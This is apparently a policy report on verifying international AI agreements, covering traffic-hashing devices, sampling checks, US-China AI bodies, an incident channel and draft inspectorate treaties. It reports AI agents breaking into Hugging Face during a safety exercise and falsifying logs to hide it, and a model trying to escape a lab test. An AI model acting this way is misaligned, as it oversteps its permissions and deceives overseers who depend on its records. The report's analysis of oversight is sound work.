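If the owner's computers calculated the hashes, they could leave out a forbidden job. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore put a narrow-purpose device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. It would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspector. A glass splitter, which divides a beam of light in two, would give the owner a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the owner could confirm that nothing else was leaking out. The inspector could use similar splitters to watch the owner's equipment. Neither side would have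 to trust a processor made by the other, which is an improvement on the British and Norwegian device.

The team has simulated part of the design in software but has not built the device. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while one typical data-centre link carries 100,000, although the team points to existing equipment that is fast enough. It expects a demonstration to cost about as much as a few engineers' pay for several months. The device would monitor the data leaving the building rather than what the chips do inside it, so inspectors would also have to make sure that data could not leave by another route. The team accepts that some information could still get past the device and wants security specialists to attack the design.

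Someone also has to repeat the sampled computations, and Harack and colleagues propose doing this in a neutral data centre that the rivals would build, maintain and guard together. The developer would send in its encrypted code and weights, and the inspecting side would send in its tests, which it could keep secret so that the developer could not prepare for them. Only the result would leave the data centre. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

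A quicker option is confidential computing, a feature of some existing AI chips that lets them run an agreed program on data the machine's operator cannot read. The chip issues a certificate showing that it is running the right program in a secure state. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that the technical design cannot rule out a manufacturer and a spy agency colluding to issue valid certificates for an insecure machine. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

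### A worked example

Suppose two countries agree to ban training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and one wants to check a data centre in the other (all figures here are invented). Each chip can perform at most 2 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour, so a run at the limit would take at least 5 million chip-hours.

Inspectors count 10,000 chips and install cameras to make sure none arrive or leave. Over the next 100 days, those chips provide 24 million chip-hours. The owner declares that they spent 22 million answering customers' queries, 1 million on training and 1 million idle. Meanwhile, devices on the cables have sent the inspectors hashes of the traffic.

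If the owner had secretly carried out a run at the limit, it could have used the declared training time and the idle time for it, but it would still have needed 3 million more chip-hours. At least 3 million of the 22 million chip-hours that it recorded as customers' queries would then be false, or about 14 per cent. The inspectors pick 30 of these records at random, giving more weight to longer jobs. The jointly trusted data centre repeats each job and reports only whether it matches. The chance that at least one of the 30 is false is

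1 − (1 − 3/22)³⁰ ≈ 0.99

If all 30 match, the inspectors can be fairly sure that the data centre did no forbidden training. They learn how many chips it has and roughly how it used them, but see no weights, code or customers' messages.

The owner still takes a risk, because the joint data centre needs the model's weights to repeat a customer's query. The inspectors never receive the weights, but a copy leaves the owner's building for the first check. The data centre could be in the owner's country, but then the inspecting side would worry more about tampering. Harack and colleagues list its location among the political choices negotiators would have to make.

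The check also becomes harder if a developer can spread one training run over many sites. At fifty data centres like this one, idle time would total 50 million chip-hours, ten times the limit, so inspectors would need meters good enough to confirm that chips reported as idle were idle. Even then, a hidden run of 5 million chip-hours would make up less than half a per cent of the customer records at the fifty sites, and finding it with the same probability would take about 1,000 checks.

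More checks also mean more false alarms. If hardware faults cause one honest record in a thousand not to match, 30 checks have a 3 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm, and 1,000 checks have a 63 per cent chance. An AI agreement would therefore need a procedure for handling them. In his working draft, Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation, while a cheat could escape blame if they dismissed every mismatch as a fault. He suggests that the two sides agree in advance on a series of steps, each revealing more than the last, to follow until they know whether a mismatch was a fault or a violation. One of his readers doubted that engineers could build anything to tell the two apart.

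### How soon the tools could be ready

Researchers broadly agree that human inspection could begin soon and that the techniques that reveal the least need more work. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware and found that those most needed for a treaty were the least mature. Meters inside chips, for example, would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely enough.

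Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but that states could after five years of serious effort. This is more optimistic than Ansari's estimate, largely because they would add separate devices to existing data centres instead of waiting for new chips. They think such devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install, but admit that nobody knows how hard or costly this would be on a large scale. Their estimate is hard to assess until someone builds a prototype.

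*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper not yet formally peer reviewed, describes six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on features built into chips and two on devices attached to them. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could use these three with little preparation, but how well they would work is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

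Scher and Thiergart emphasise that inspectors can make up for some of this immaturity if the host gives them more access. But a suspicious state will be very reluctant to grant it. An agreement signed soon would therefore rely most on visits and interviews, which have prompted accusations of spying in the past, while one signed later could rely more on devices.

### Whether the tools would be enough

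Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI agreements credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Some readers who commented on Cankaya's draft were less hopeful. One argued that making every computation repeatable would slow down honest and forbidden work alike, giving owners a strong reason to keep serious work off the monitored chips. Another pointed out that the scheme fails if a government and its companies can build data centres that the inspectors do not know about. Cankaya accepts this and regards it as mainly a political problem, but it means that confidential checks can be no more reliable than the chip inventory.

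Baker and colleagues note that even a perfect check that a model used less than a certain amount of computing would not prove that the model is safe. The limit will also restrict capabilities less as better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing. As a precaution, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not adequately verify.

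The hardest objection for engineers to answer may be about who makes the chips. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to protect chips from tampering between design and production, finds none sufficient alone, and recommends combining several. Harack and colleagues add that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. China therefore cannot be sure that an American-designed chip has no hidden function, and the United States cannot be sure of a chip from the Chinese company Huawei.

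This matters more if the chip can enforce the agreement as well as report on it. Ansari describes one design in which each chip has a usage allowance that runs down as it works and must be renewed under licence. If Washington controlled the licences, it could shut down Chinese data centres during a crisis by refusing renewals. China would have good reason to reject such chips even if it did not intend to cheat. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, but this would help only if China believed that the chips could not be shut down any other way.

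Separate devices on the cables would reduce this dependence. They do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two sides could make them together in an older type of factory, as Harack and colleagues propose. But inspectors would still need a complete inventory of AI chips, which is easiest to keep while only a few companies can make them. Ansari warns that more companies may be able to make the chips before the most useful tools are ready. China has reason to want this, because its dependence on those few companies makes it vulnerable to export controls. As China makes more of its own chips, it will have less to fear from foreign hardware, but other governments will find it harder to count its chips unless it lets inspectors into its factories as well as its data centres.

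## What states have joined and refused in AI since 2023

AI inspectors can use these tools only in countries that let them in, and no government has yet had to decide whether to do so. But since Britain held the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States and China have each joined some AI bodies and refused to join others. None of these bodies can compel a government or a company to disclose anything, so fear of spying is a weak explanation for staying out.

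| Body | What it does | Who does the work | Information it uses | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of safety institutes | Develops and compares tests of AI models | Staff of each national institute | Joint tests and what members share | Member | Outside |
| CnAISDA | Represents China abroad, advises its government | Experts at existing Chinese institutions | Their own research | Outside | Chinese body |
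| World AI Cooperation Organization | Promotes global AI governance | Member governments | What members volunteer | Outside | Founder |
| UN scientific panel | Summarises research on civilian AI | 40 scientists serving in a personal capacity | Mainly published research | Voted against its membership | Voted for its membership |
| US-China dialogue | Is meant to exchange test methods and warnings | Officials of both governments | What each side chooses to send | Member | Member |

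### The safety institutes

Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced AI models around the time of the Bletchley summit. In November 2024 they formed a network with Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union. China had signed the Bletchley declaration on AI risks but was not a founding member of the network.

In 2025 the British and American institutes and the network all dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's new name describes technical work rather than regulation, which probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay.

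Both institutes work with security agencies. The American one formed a task force in 2024 with the National Security Agency and the departments of defence, energy and homeland security. The British one works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. They have good reason to, because much of the knowledge needed to test whether a model can help with a weapon or a cyberattack is secret. But a Chinese company that gave either institute an unreleased model would be giving it to a partner of a rival state's intelligence service.

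The American centre also tests Chinese models without an invitation. In September 2025 it reported that, when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. His department published the results and also promotes American exports, so Beijing could reasonably see them as advertising, even if the measurements are sound.

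The testers needed nothing from Beijing because DeepSeek publishes its weights. Chinese testers cannot do the same with the best American models, whose weights are secret. Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict access to their models in China, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). So if the two countries let each other test their leading commercial models, the United States would expose more than China.

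Washington accuses Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) described a White House memo alleging "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of such campaigns and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. China called the charge "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

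Whether or not the accusation is true, even an inspector who only questions a model could use its answers to copy part of what makes it valuable. This copying, called distillation, usually takes far more answers than a safety test, so limiting the number of questions would reduce the risk. The developer could also record every question, although the record would show the developer what the inspectors were looking for.

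### China's own bodies

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025 as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions, which saved the government from choosing one of them. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize.

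In mid-2025 CnAISDA's main work was to speak for China abroad, and it did not appear equipped to test advanced models itself. That makes it a safe partner for talks, since its experts have few secrets to let slip. But if the British institute offered its test results, CnAISDA might have none to give in return. Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA's leaders had credibly claimed government support, but that the exact relationship was unclear. A foreign government therefore could not be sure that a promise from CnAISDA would bind the Chinese government.

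China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai in July 2025. It started a year later with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. The Associated Press reported that some observers saw it as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains that includes Japan, Britain and Australia. In the same month, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

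Few of these countries develop advanced models, so they give up little by joining and may gain technology or training. Their membership is weak evidence that they trust China with sensitive information, just as accepting nuclear inspections doesn't necessarily show that an American ally trusts the inspectors. If Russia, for example, agreed to report an accident in one of its own AI systems to an office in Shanghai, that would be stronger evidence of trust.

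### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposes its 40 members and the Assembly appoints them for three years, with no more than two from any country. They serve in a personal capacity, like the scientists who advised WHO on the origin of Covid-19. Their main task is to summarize research in an annual report, which may inform policy but must not prescribe it. Military AI is outside their mandate, and they cannot demand data from a company or a government.

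The United States opposed even this. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and China voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Washington was more likely worried that the panel would lead to UN rules than that it would shut out American experts or reveal American secrets, since two of the members were American and the scientists would be reading published papers. Secretary-General António Guterres did call for a global system of AI governance when governments met in Geneva in July, according to Brookings.

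At a summit in New Delhi, also in February 2026, the American delegation rejected international efforts to govern AI while promoting American AI exports, as Dallas Express' *U.S. Reveals Tech Corps, Financing, And Standards To Power Global AI Adoption* (2026) reported. Yet the United States joined China and more than 80 other countries in endorsing the summit's voluntary declaration, which gave no institution any authority over American companies.

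### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a joint appeal for oversight of advanced AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It also asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

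The Call's last request is for UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would be "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This falls well short of demanding an inspectorate, because an institution could "enable" verification by publishing methods or certifying equipment while governments did the checking themselves. The Call does not specify who would measure a model's capabilities, what the thresholds would be, or whether states would have to do anything after they met. Hindustan Times (2026) notes that the Call is not binding and creates no agency.

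Twenty-two leaders signed the Call at its launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. No permanent member of the UN Security Council signed at the launch, though the Call remains open to other leaders. Of the ten founders of the safety-institute network, Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union signed, while Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and the United States did not. This suggests that a government willing to test models with its partners may be unwilling to back an international institution.

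Most of the signatories have less to expose than the countries that did not sign. Independent testers with "sufficient access" would spend much of their time in American and Chinese companies, and Britain and France also have important AI laboratories. But countries can have many other reasons for not signing. The Call appeared a few days before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, when a close American ally might not have wanted to take a position before Trump did.

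The signatories also ask, in their own interest, that governments strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits, and they want trusted evaluation in all regions. A country with no testers of its own has to rely on the American centre's opinion of Chinese models and on Beijing's reply. An international body could reduce that country's dependence on both powers, even if neither joined.

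### The US-China channel

The first official talks on AI between Washington and Beijing took place in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised the "misuse of AI" by China and others, while the Chinese protested against American "restrictions and pressure" (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*). Four people who attended said that the Chinese treated runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*). Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said that China naturally sees an American proposal to limit any capability "as being a trap". He was describing the other side's motives, but the Chinese delegates' focus on export controls fits his description.

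That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks on AI lapsed when Trump took office. Asia Society mainly blames how Washington had staffed them. A White House official and an acting special envoy at the State Department had led the American side, and the envoy's post ended when the president changed. China had sent officials from the foreign ministry department that deals with North America.

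The United States and China returned to the idea of AI talks in the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's model Mythos to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). This time the US Treasury took charge. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the planned talks as the first of Trump's second term to deal only with AI.

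Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, China's senior economic official, in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters that Washington had proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. After the summit in Washington that week, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a further meeting in November (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)). But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what a notification would contain.

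In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release "and for keeping human judgment firmly in command" (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). He warned that the two sides should have no illusions about their differences (Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026)).

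Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported on 24 November that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should prevent security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control".

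Bessent's wording leaves the scope uncertain. He spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions" and then of not leaving "major military actions" to AI. A drone that chose its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. On 30 September, seven weeks before the meeting, the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could start relying on machines' recommendations.

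### What the channel would carry, and who would run it

American specialists have suggested different thresholds for a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and thought anything affecting nuclear command systems should be reported quickly to both leaders.

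The choice of threshold would make a large difference. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Triolo's threshold would cover this, but Chan's might not, because the agents did not shut down anything like a hospital. A low threshold would give governments earlier warning and reveal more about how a country's newest models fail. With a high threshold, they would mostly hear about harm that had already happened.

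Triolo thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. The American centre is an obvious candidate because it can check a report by testing the model, but its work with the National Security Agency would make China wary. CnAISDA would be less threatening to Americans but may lack the equipment to investigate and the authority to make a company answer. The drawback of leaving the work to Bessent's and He Lifeng's offices is that the same officials negotiate tariffs. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), an opinion column in The Korea Times, argues that the talks must stay separate from the economic contest so that neither side uses the risk of catastrophe as a bargaining chip.

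Triolo also thought that the channel could stay useful in tense periods but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. If one side warns that a model has found a flaw in hospital software, for example, the other learns how to attack hospitals that have not yet fixed it.

### What companies need not report

Triolo said that each government would need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to it before it could warn the other. Lee and Hedlin observed that neither US federal law nor the White House accord of September 2026 requires such reports. Six companies signed the accord, which lists only what "we believe each company should" do. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a commentary by someone who negotiated binding security agreements with companies for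 the US government, observes that the firms use the word "will" only when they promise to meet regularly. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, but to a state emergency agency rather than to the officials who would use the channel between the governments.

China has required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours since November 2025. The rule should cover an AI agent that broke into a Chinese hospital's network, but not necessarily a model that tried and failed to escape during a laboratory test. Chinese officials can order a company to answer questions, but they first have to know there is something to ask about. The Korea Times, citing the research group Concordia AI, reports that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety evaluations with any release in the past year.

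Sometimes the company itself doesn't know that its agents are responsible for an attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, the agents were active from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Even with a perfect reporting law, the US government could not have told China whose agents they were until a week after the attack ended.

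Suppose, with invented figures, that a company notices 90 per cent of serious incidents and reports half of those to its government, which passes on 60 per cent of the reports to another country. That country would then learn of only 27 per cent of incidents. If a reporting law raised the share of noticed incidents that the company reports from 50 to 95 per cent, the other country would learn of 51 per cent.

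Such a law would also make silence more informative. If Beijing thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a serious American incident in a given month, a month without a warning would lower that estimate to 15 per cent under the weaker system and 11 per cent under the stronger one. But Washington could no longer claim that it had not known, so if an incident came to light later, China would have better grounds to conclude that the United States had hidden it. A government might still keep quiet for fear of the consequences, as can happen with disease outbreaks.

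### Exposure or the race

American officials have mostly objected to losing their lead or their freedom to act. Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as ABP Live's *APEC Summit* reported. After the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". These statements are compatible if he would accept a bargain with Xi but no international authority. Washington and Moscow made similar bargains in their missile treaties, which used no international inspectors. But even inspectors who kept every secret would not satisfy Trump's condition, because it concerns money.

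David Sacks, one of his advisers on AI, made the more serious argument that China had "already rejected" a slowdown and that, unlike with the Soviet Union, "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Sacks worries that inspectors would see too little in China, which is different from a government's fear that they would see too much at home. The two concerns are related, since verification would be easier if the United States and China both opened their data centres.

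Yet his administration has accepted an understanding on military AI that would be even harder to verify than a limit on training. Sacks could reply that a secret Chinese breach of that promise would harm the United States less than being overtaken while it held back. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes the strength of the checks he would demand depend on how harmful he thinks a slowdown would be. He evidently sees fairly little danger in carrying on, since he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Better verification alone might therefore not persuade him to accept a limit on training.

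China has complained more about containment than about spying. In July 2026 Xi called for AI to stay "always under human control" but opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, warned that safety talks could become another way to hold back China's technology. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, the foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state newspaper Global Times called his proposals a "Cold War playbook".

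The complaint is partly true. In his essay, Amodei called for cooperation with China but also for continued limits on its chips. Bessent said on 20 November that "we must stay ahead", four days after his government tightened those limits. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), concluded that Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, which American officials hardly deny.

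But the complaint is also convenient, because it lets Beijing delay limits on its own companies while it tries to catch up. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that to get a mutual deal, Washington must be ready to threaten to slow China's progress. China takes a similar position on nuclear weapons. The same Global Times article calls three-way arms talks neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. A country that is behind can object on these grounds even if it fully trusts the inspectors.

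Chinese officials fear American AI. Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, wrote in September that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could help to "weaponize" flaws in computer systems and threaten China's critical infrastructure. That fear gives China reason to want warnings and some insight into American models. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said in the same week that the two countries "should go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI. In an analysis of the May summit, Fudan University (2026) also judged the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

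The wish to keep racing therefore explains the American refusals better than fear of exposure does. Washington voted against a panel that reads published research, but agreed to a channel and an exchange of test methods that could reveal much more. It also dislikes outside authority, though that motive is hard to separate from the wish to race because an international body might restrain American companies. China's record is harder to interpret, since it joined most of what was offered and gave no public reason for staying off the Call. Its stated objections also concern its place in the race more than its secrets.

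But nobody has yet asked China for a full list of its chips or the United States for access to unreleased models, so neither government's fear of exposure has been seriously tested. The distillation dispute and American companies' limits on access from China suggest that the fear would be strong if such a request came. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks even the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows.

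Before the September summit, Yuyuan Tantian wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States showed that its safety rules were "equally effective for its own model companies". Congress could meet much of that condition by requiring American companies to report incidents and submit to testing, without letting Chinese officials into American laboratories. If Beijing still refused to discuss limits, its complaint about one-sided rules would look much more like a pretext.

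## Draft designs for an AI inspectorate

Several draft designs for an AI inspectorate would require members, including China if it joined, to hand over a full list of their AI chips. Researchers and campaigners wrote these drafts, so the clauses reflect what they think Washington and Beijing could accept, which may differ from what either government would accept.

The most detailed draft design is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that fears superintelligence would cause human extinction. They concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

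### The MIRI draft

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in declared buildings under constant monitoring. Governments would also have to stop research that could lead to superintelligence.

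Under Article III, an Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, and it can act only when both agree. Each can also veto decisions of the secretariat, which the draft calls the Coalition Technical Body. Both must agree to dismiss its director-general, so Washington could not organise a dismissal like José Bustani's without Beijing's consent. But the draft does not specify who employs the rest of the staff, and it lacks the chemical weapons treaty's rule that secretariat staff must not take instructions from governments.

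This gap matters less than it did in UNSCOM, because the two powers would do much of the inspecting openly and in their own names. Article IV requires American and Chinese inspectors at the site to approve in writing each training run above 10²² FLOP. The developer must report all its training code and data. Inspectors may not take any data away, but a Chinese official could study an American company's code and then refuse permission for the run. The code would probably contain few new ideas, because these runs may use only methods that the secretariat has already approved.

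Article X has each of the two powers run its own verification effort, using its own intelligence and the secretariat's information. The secretariat must give both powers everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, so neither would have to wonder what the other had received. UNSCOM's officials were left wondering in this way when Washington gave them only extracts from its eavesdropping.

Article X's rule on unfiltered sharing conflicts with other promises in the MIRI draft. The secretariat can demand copies of a model during training, but under Article XIII, states will not get access to models they did not train. Read literally, Article X would send those copies to the rival power. Inspectors are also supposed to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, and the secretariat must protect the names of whistleblowers. The draft does not settle which rule takes priority. Negotiators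 could limit the unfiltered sharing to evidence of compliance, but a staff member would then have to decide what counted as evidence, and both rivals would have to trust that person.

The rule would also discourage governments from sharing intelligence. Members may give the secretariat tips but do not have to. If Washington handed over a satellite photograph of a Chinese site, Beijing would receive it too and could learn how good the satellite was, so Washington would probably send only its less revealing evidence. Carnegie and Carson wanted a body that kept members' intelligence secret, but this one would have to show it to the state it incriminated.

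Members also promise not to interfere with one another's national technical means, which in this draft include "cyber" capabilities. Members must use these means in line with international law, but governments disagree about whether that law allows them to break into foreign computers solely to gather information. Beijing could therefore reasonably fear that the promise would bar it from obstructing American hacking.

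Security services would find the whistleblower clauses at least as hard to accept. People who reported violations in good faith could do so anonymously, and no confidentiality agreement could bind them. Members would have to offer them and their families asylum. The four researchers cite as a precedent the CIA Act of 1949, which let the United States admit up to a hundred defectors a year, along with their families. That precedent would be unlikely to reassure Chinese officials. A member that punished a whistleblower would violate the agreement, but the Council would have to make that finding, and the accused member could veto it if it had a seat on the Council.

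The draft does offer China something in return for its list of chips. Sales of AI chips between members would normally be approved, so joining should loosen the American export controls. The researchers estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and Beijing would be more willing to declare these if it could buy more legally. But sales of chipmaking machines would still need the Council's consent, so Washington could keep China dependent on foreign factories, which is part of what Beijing means by containment.

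### Agencies with other members

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book about superintelligence, shares most of its wording with the MIRI draft but assigns power differently. An International Superintelligence Agency would employ its own inspectors. Its 15-member council would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by a conference of all member states. A majority of the council could order a challenge inspection, and no member would have a veto. Member states would fund the agency on a scale based on the UN's. An agency convened by the UN might look roughly like this.

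Other proposals start from the IAEA. In 2023 academics, companies and public figures, including the Pope and the UN Secretary-General, suggested an "IAEA for AI", mostly without explaining how it would work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) tries to supply the details. The agency would grow out of the network of safety institutes, which consists mainly of American allies. The institutes would first test models and compare results, then agree on standards, and then check whether companies kept to them. Belfield does not rule out Chinese membership, but the early stages would work without it.

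In the later stages, the agency would combine inspectors with checks on the chips. An auditor could send coded queries to chips chosen at random, and a chip that did not respond in time might be in use for a secret training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that nobody had tampered with the chips. A separate agreement would bar a country from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified that country's regulation.

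Belfield compares this design with a less intrusive one, an International AI Organisation that would certify countries' regulators, much as the UN's aviation agency does, rather than inspect companies. Foreign inspectors would not need to enter laboratories. But an audit of a government's own regulators would not reassure a rival that suspected that government of cheating.

| | US-China coalition (MIRI draft) | UN-style agency | Allied agency | Inspectors and on-chip checks |
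|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Ban large training runs, track chips, restrict research | Much the same | Set standards, monitor companies, share benefits | Also detect secret training and smuggled chips |
| Members | Open to all, but the US and China decide | Open to all, with a 15-seat council | American allies at first | States that want advanced chips |
| Staff | American and Chinese inspectors, plus a secretariat | The agency's own inspectors | National safety institutes at first | The agency's auditors |
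| Inspection trigger | Credible information and both powers' consent | Credible information and a majority vote | No inspections at first | Random audits |
| Intelligence rule | Tips optional; both powers see them | Tips optional; the agency must protect them | Institutes share test results | Agency relies on chip records and usage reports |
| Protection of secrets | Supervised access, but nothing withheld from the two powers | Declared training runs stay confidential unless they break the treaty | Secure channels; public results can omit details | Auditors see whether chips are busy, not what they compute |
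| Right of exit | 12 months' notice; chips removed or disabled | By precedent, 3 to 12 months' notice | Cooperation is voluntary | States that lose certification cannot import advanced chips |

### The right to leave

The MIRI draft puts heavy conditions on leaving. A state must give a year's notice and, during that year, send its large groups of chips and its chipmaking machines abroad or make them permanently inoperable. Other states could still attack it after it left if it tried to build superintelligence. The terms are this strict because a state with a large stock of chips could break the limits almost at once. By the draft's figures, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours, and a run a hundred times larger in about 12 days.

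*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a much easier exit. NATO's members and China would sign a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions under which AI development could safely resume. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave earlier on four months' notice.

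Finke chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal because four months is the fastest anyone has built a leading AI data centre. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to catch up, members would have time to leave and stay ahead of it. The notice period is short, in the bottom third of those in 86 international agreements that other researchers studied. Without such an outside threat, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

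Governments will sign an agreement more readily if they can leave it easily, but this also makes inspections riskier to accept. A government could spend five years learning how its rival's data centres work, then leave and use that knowledge. MIRI's terms reduce this danger by taking away the chips of any country that leaves, but they require each government to promise in advance to dismantle an industry its economy and armed forces may depend on. The US Senate seems unlikely to approve that promise, and Washington and Beijing seem unlikely to expect each other to keep it.

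### An undeclared data centre

Suppose an American satellite photographs a building in western China with a new electrical substation and an unusually warm roof. China has not declared the building and says it is a metalworks. American analysts think it holds 10,000 H100 chips, which alone would draw 7 megawatts. MIRI's researchers think a data centre of about this size is the smallest that intelligence services could probably find.

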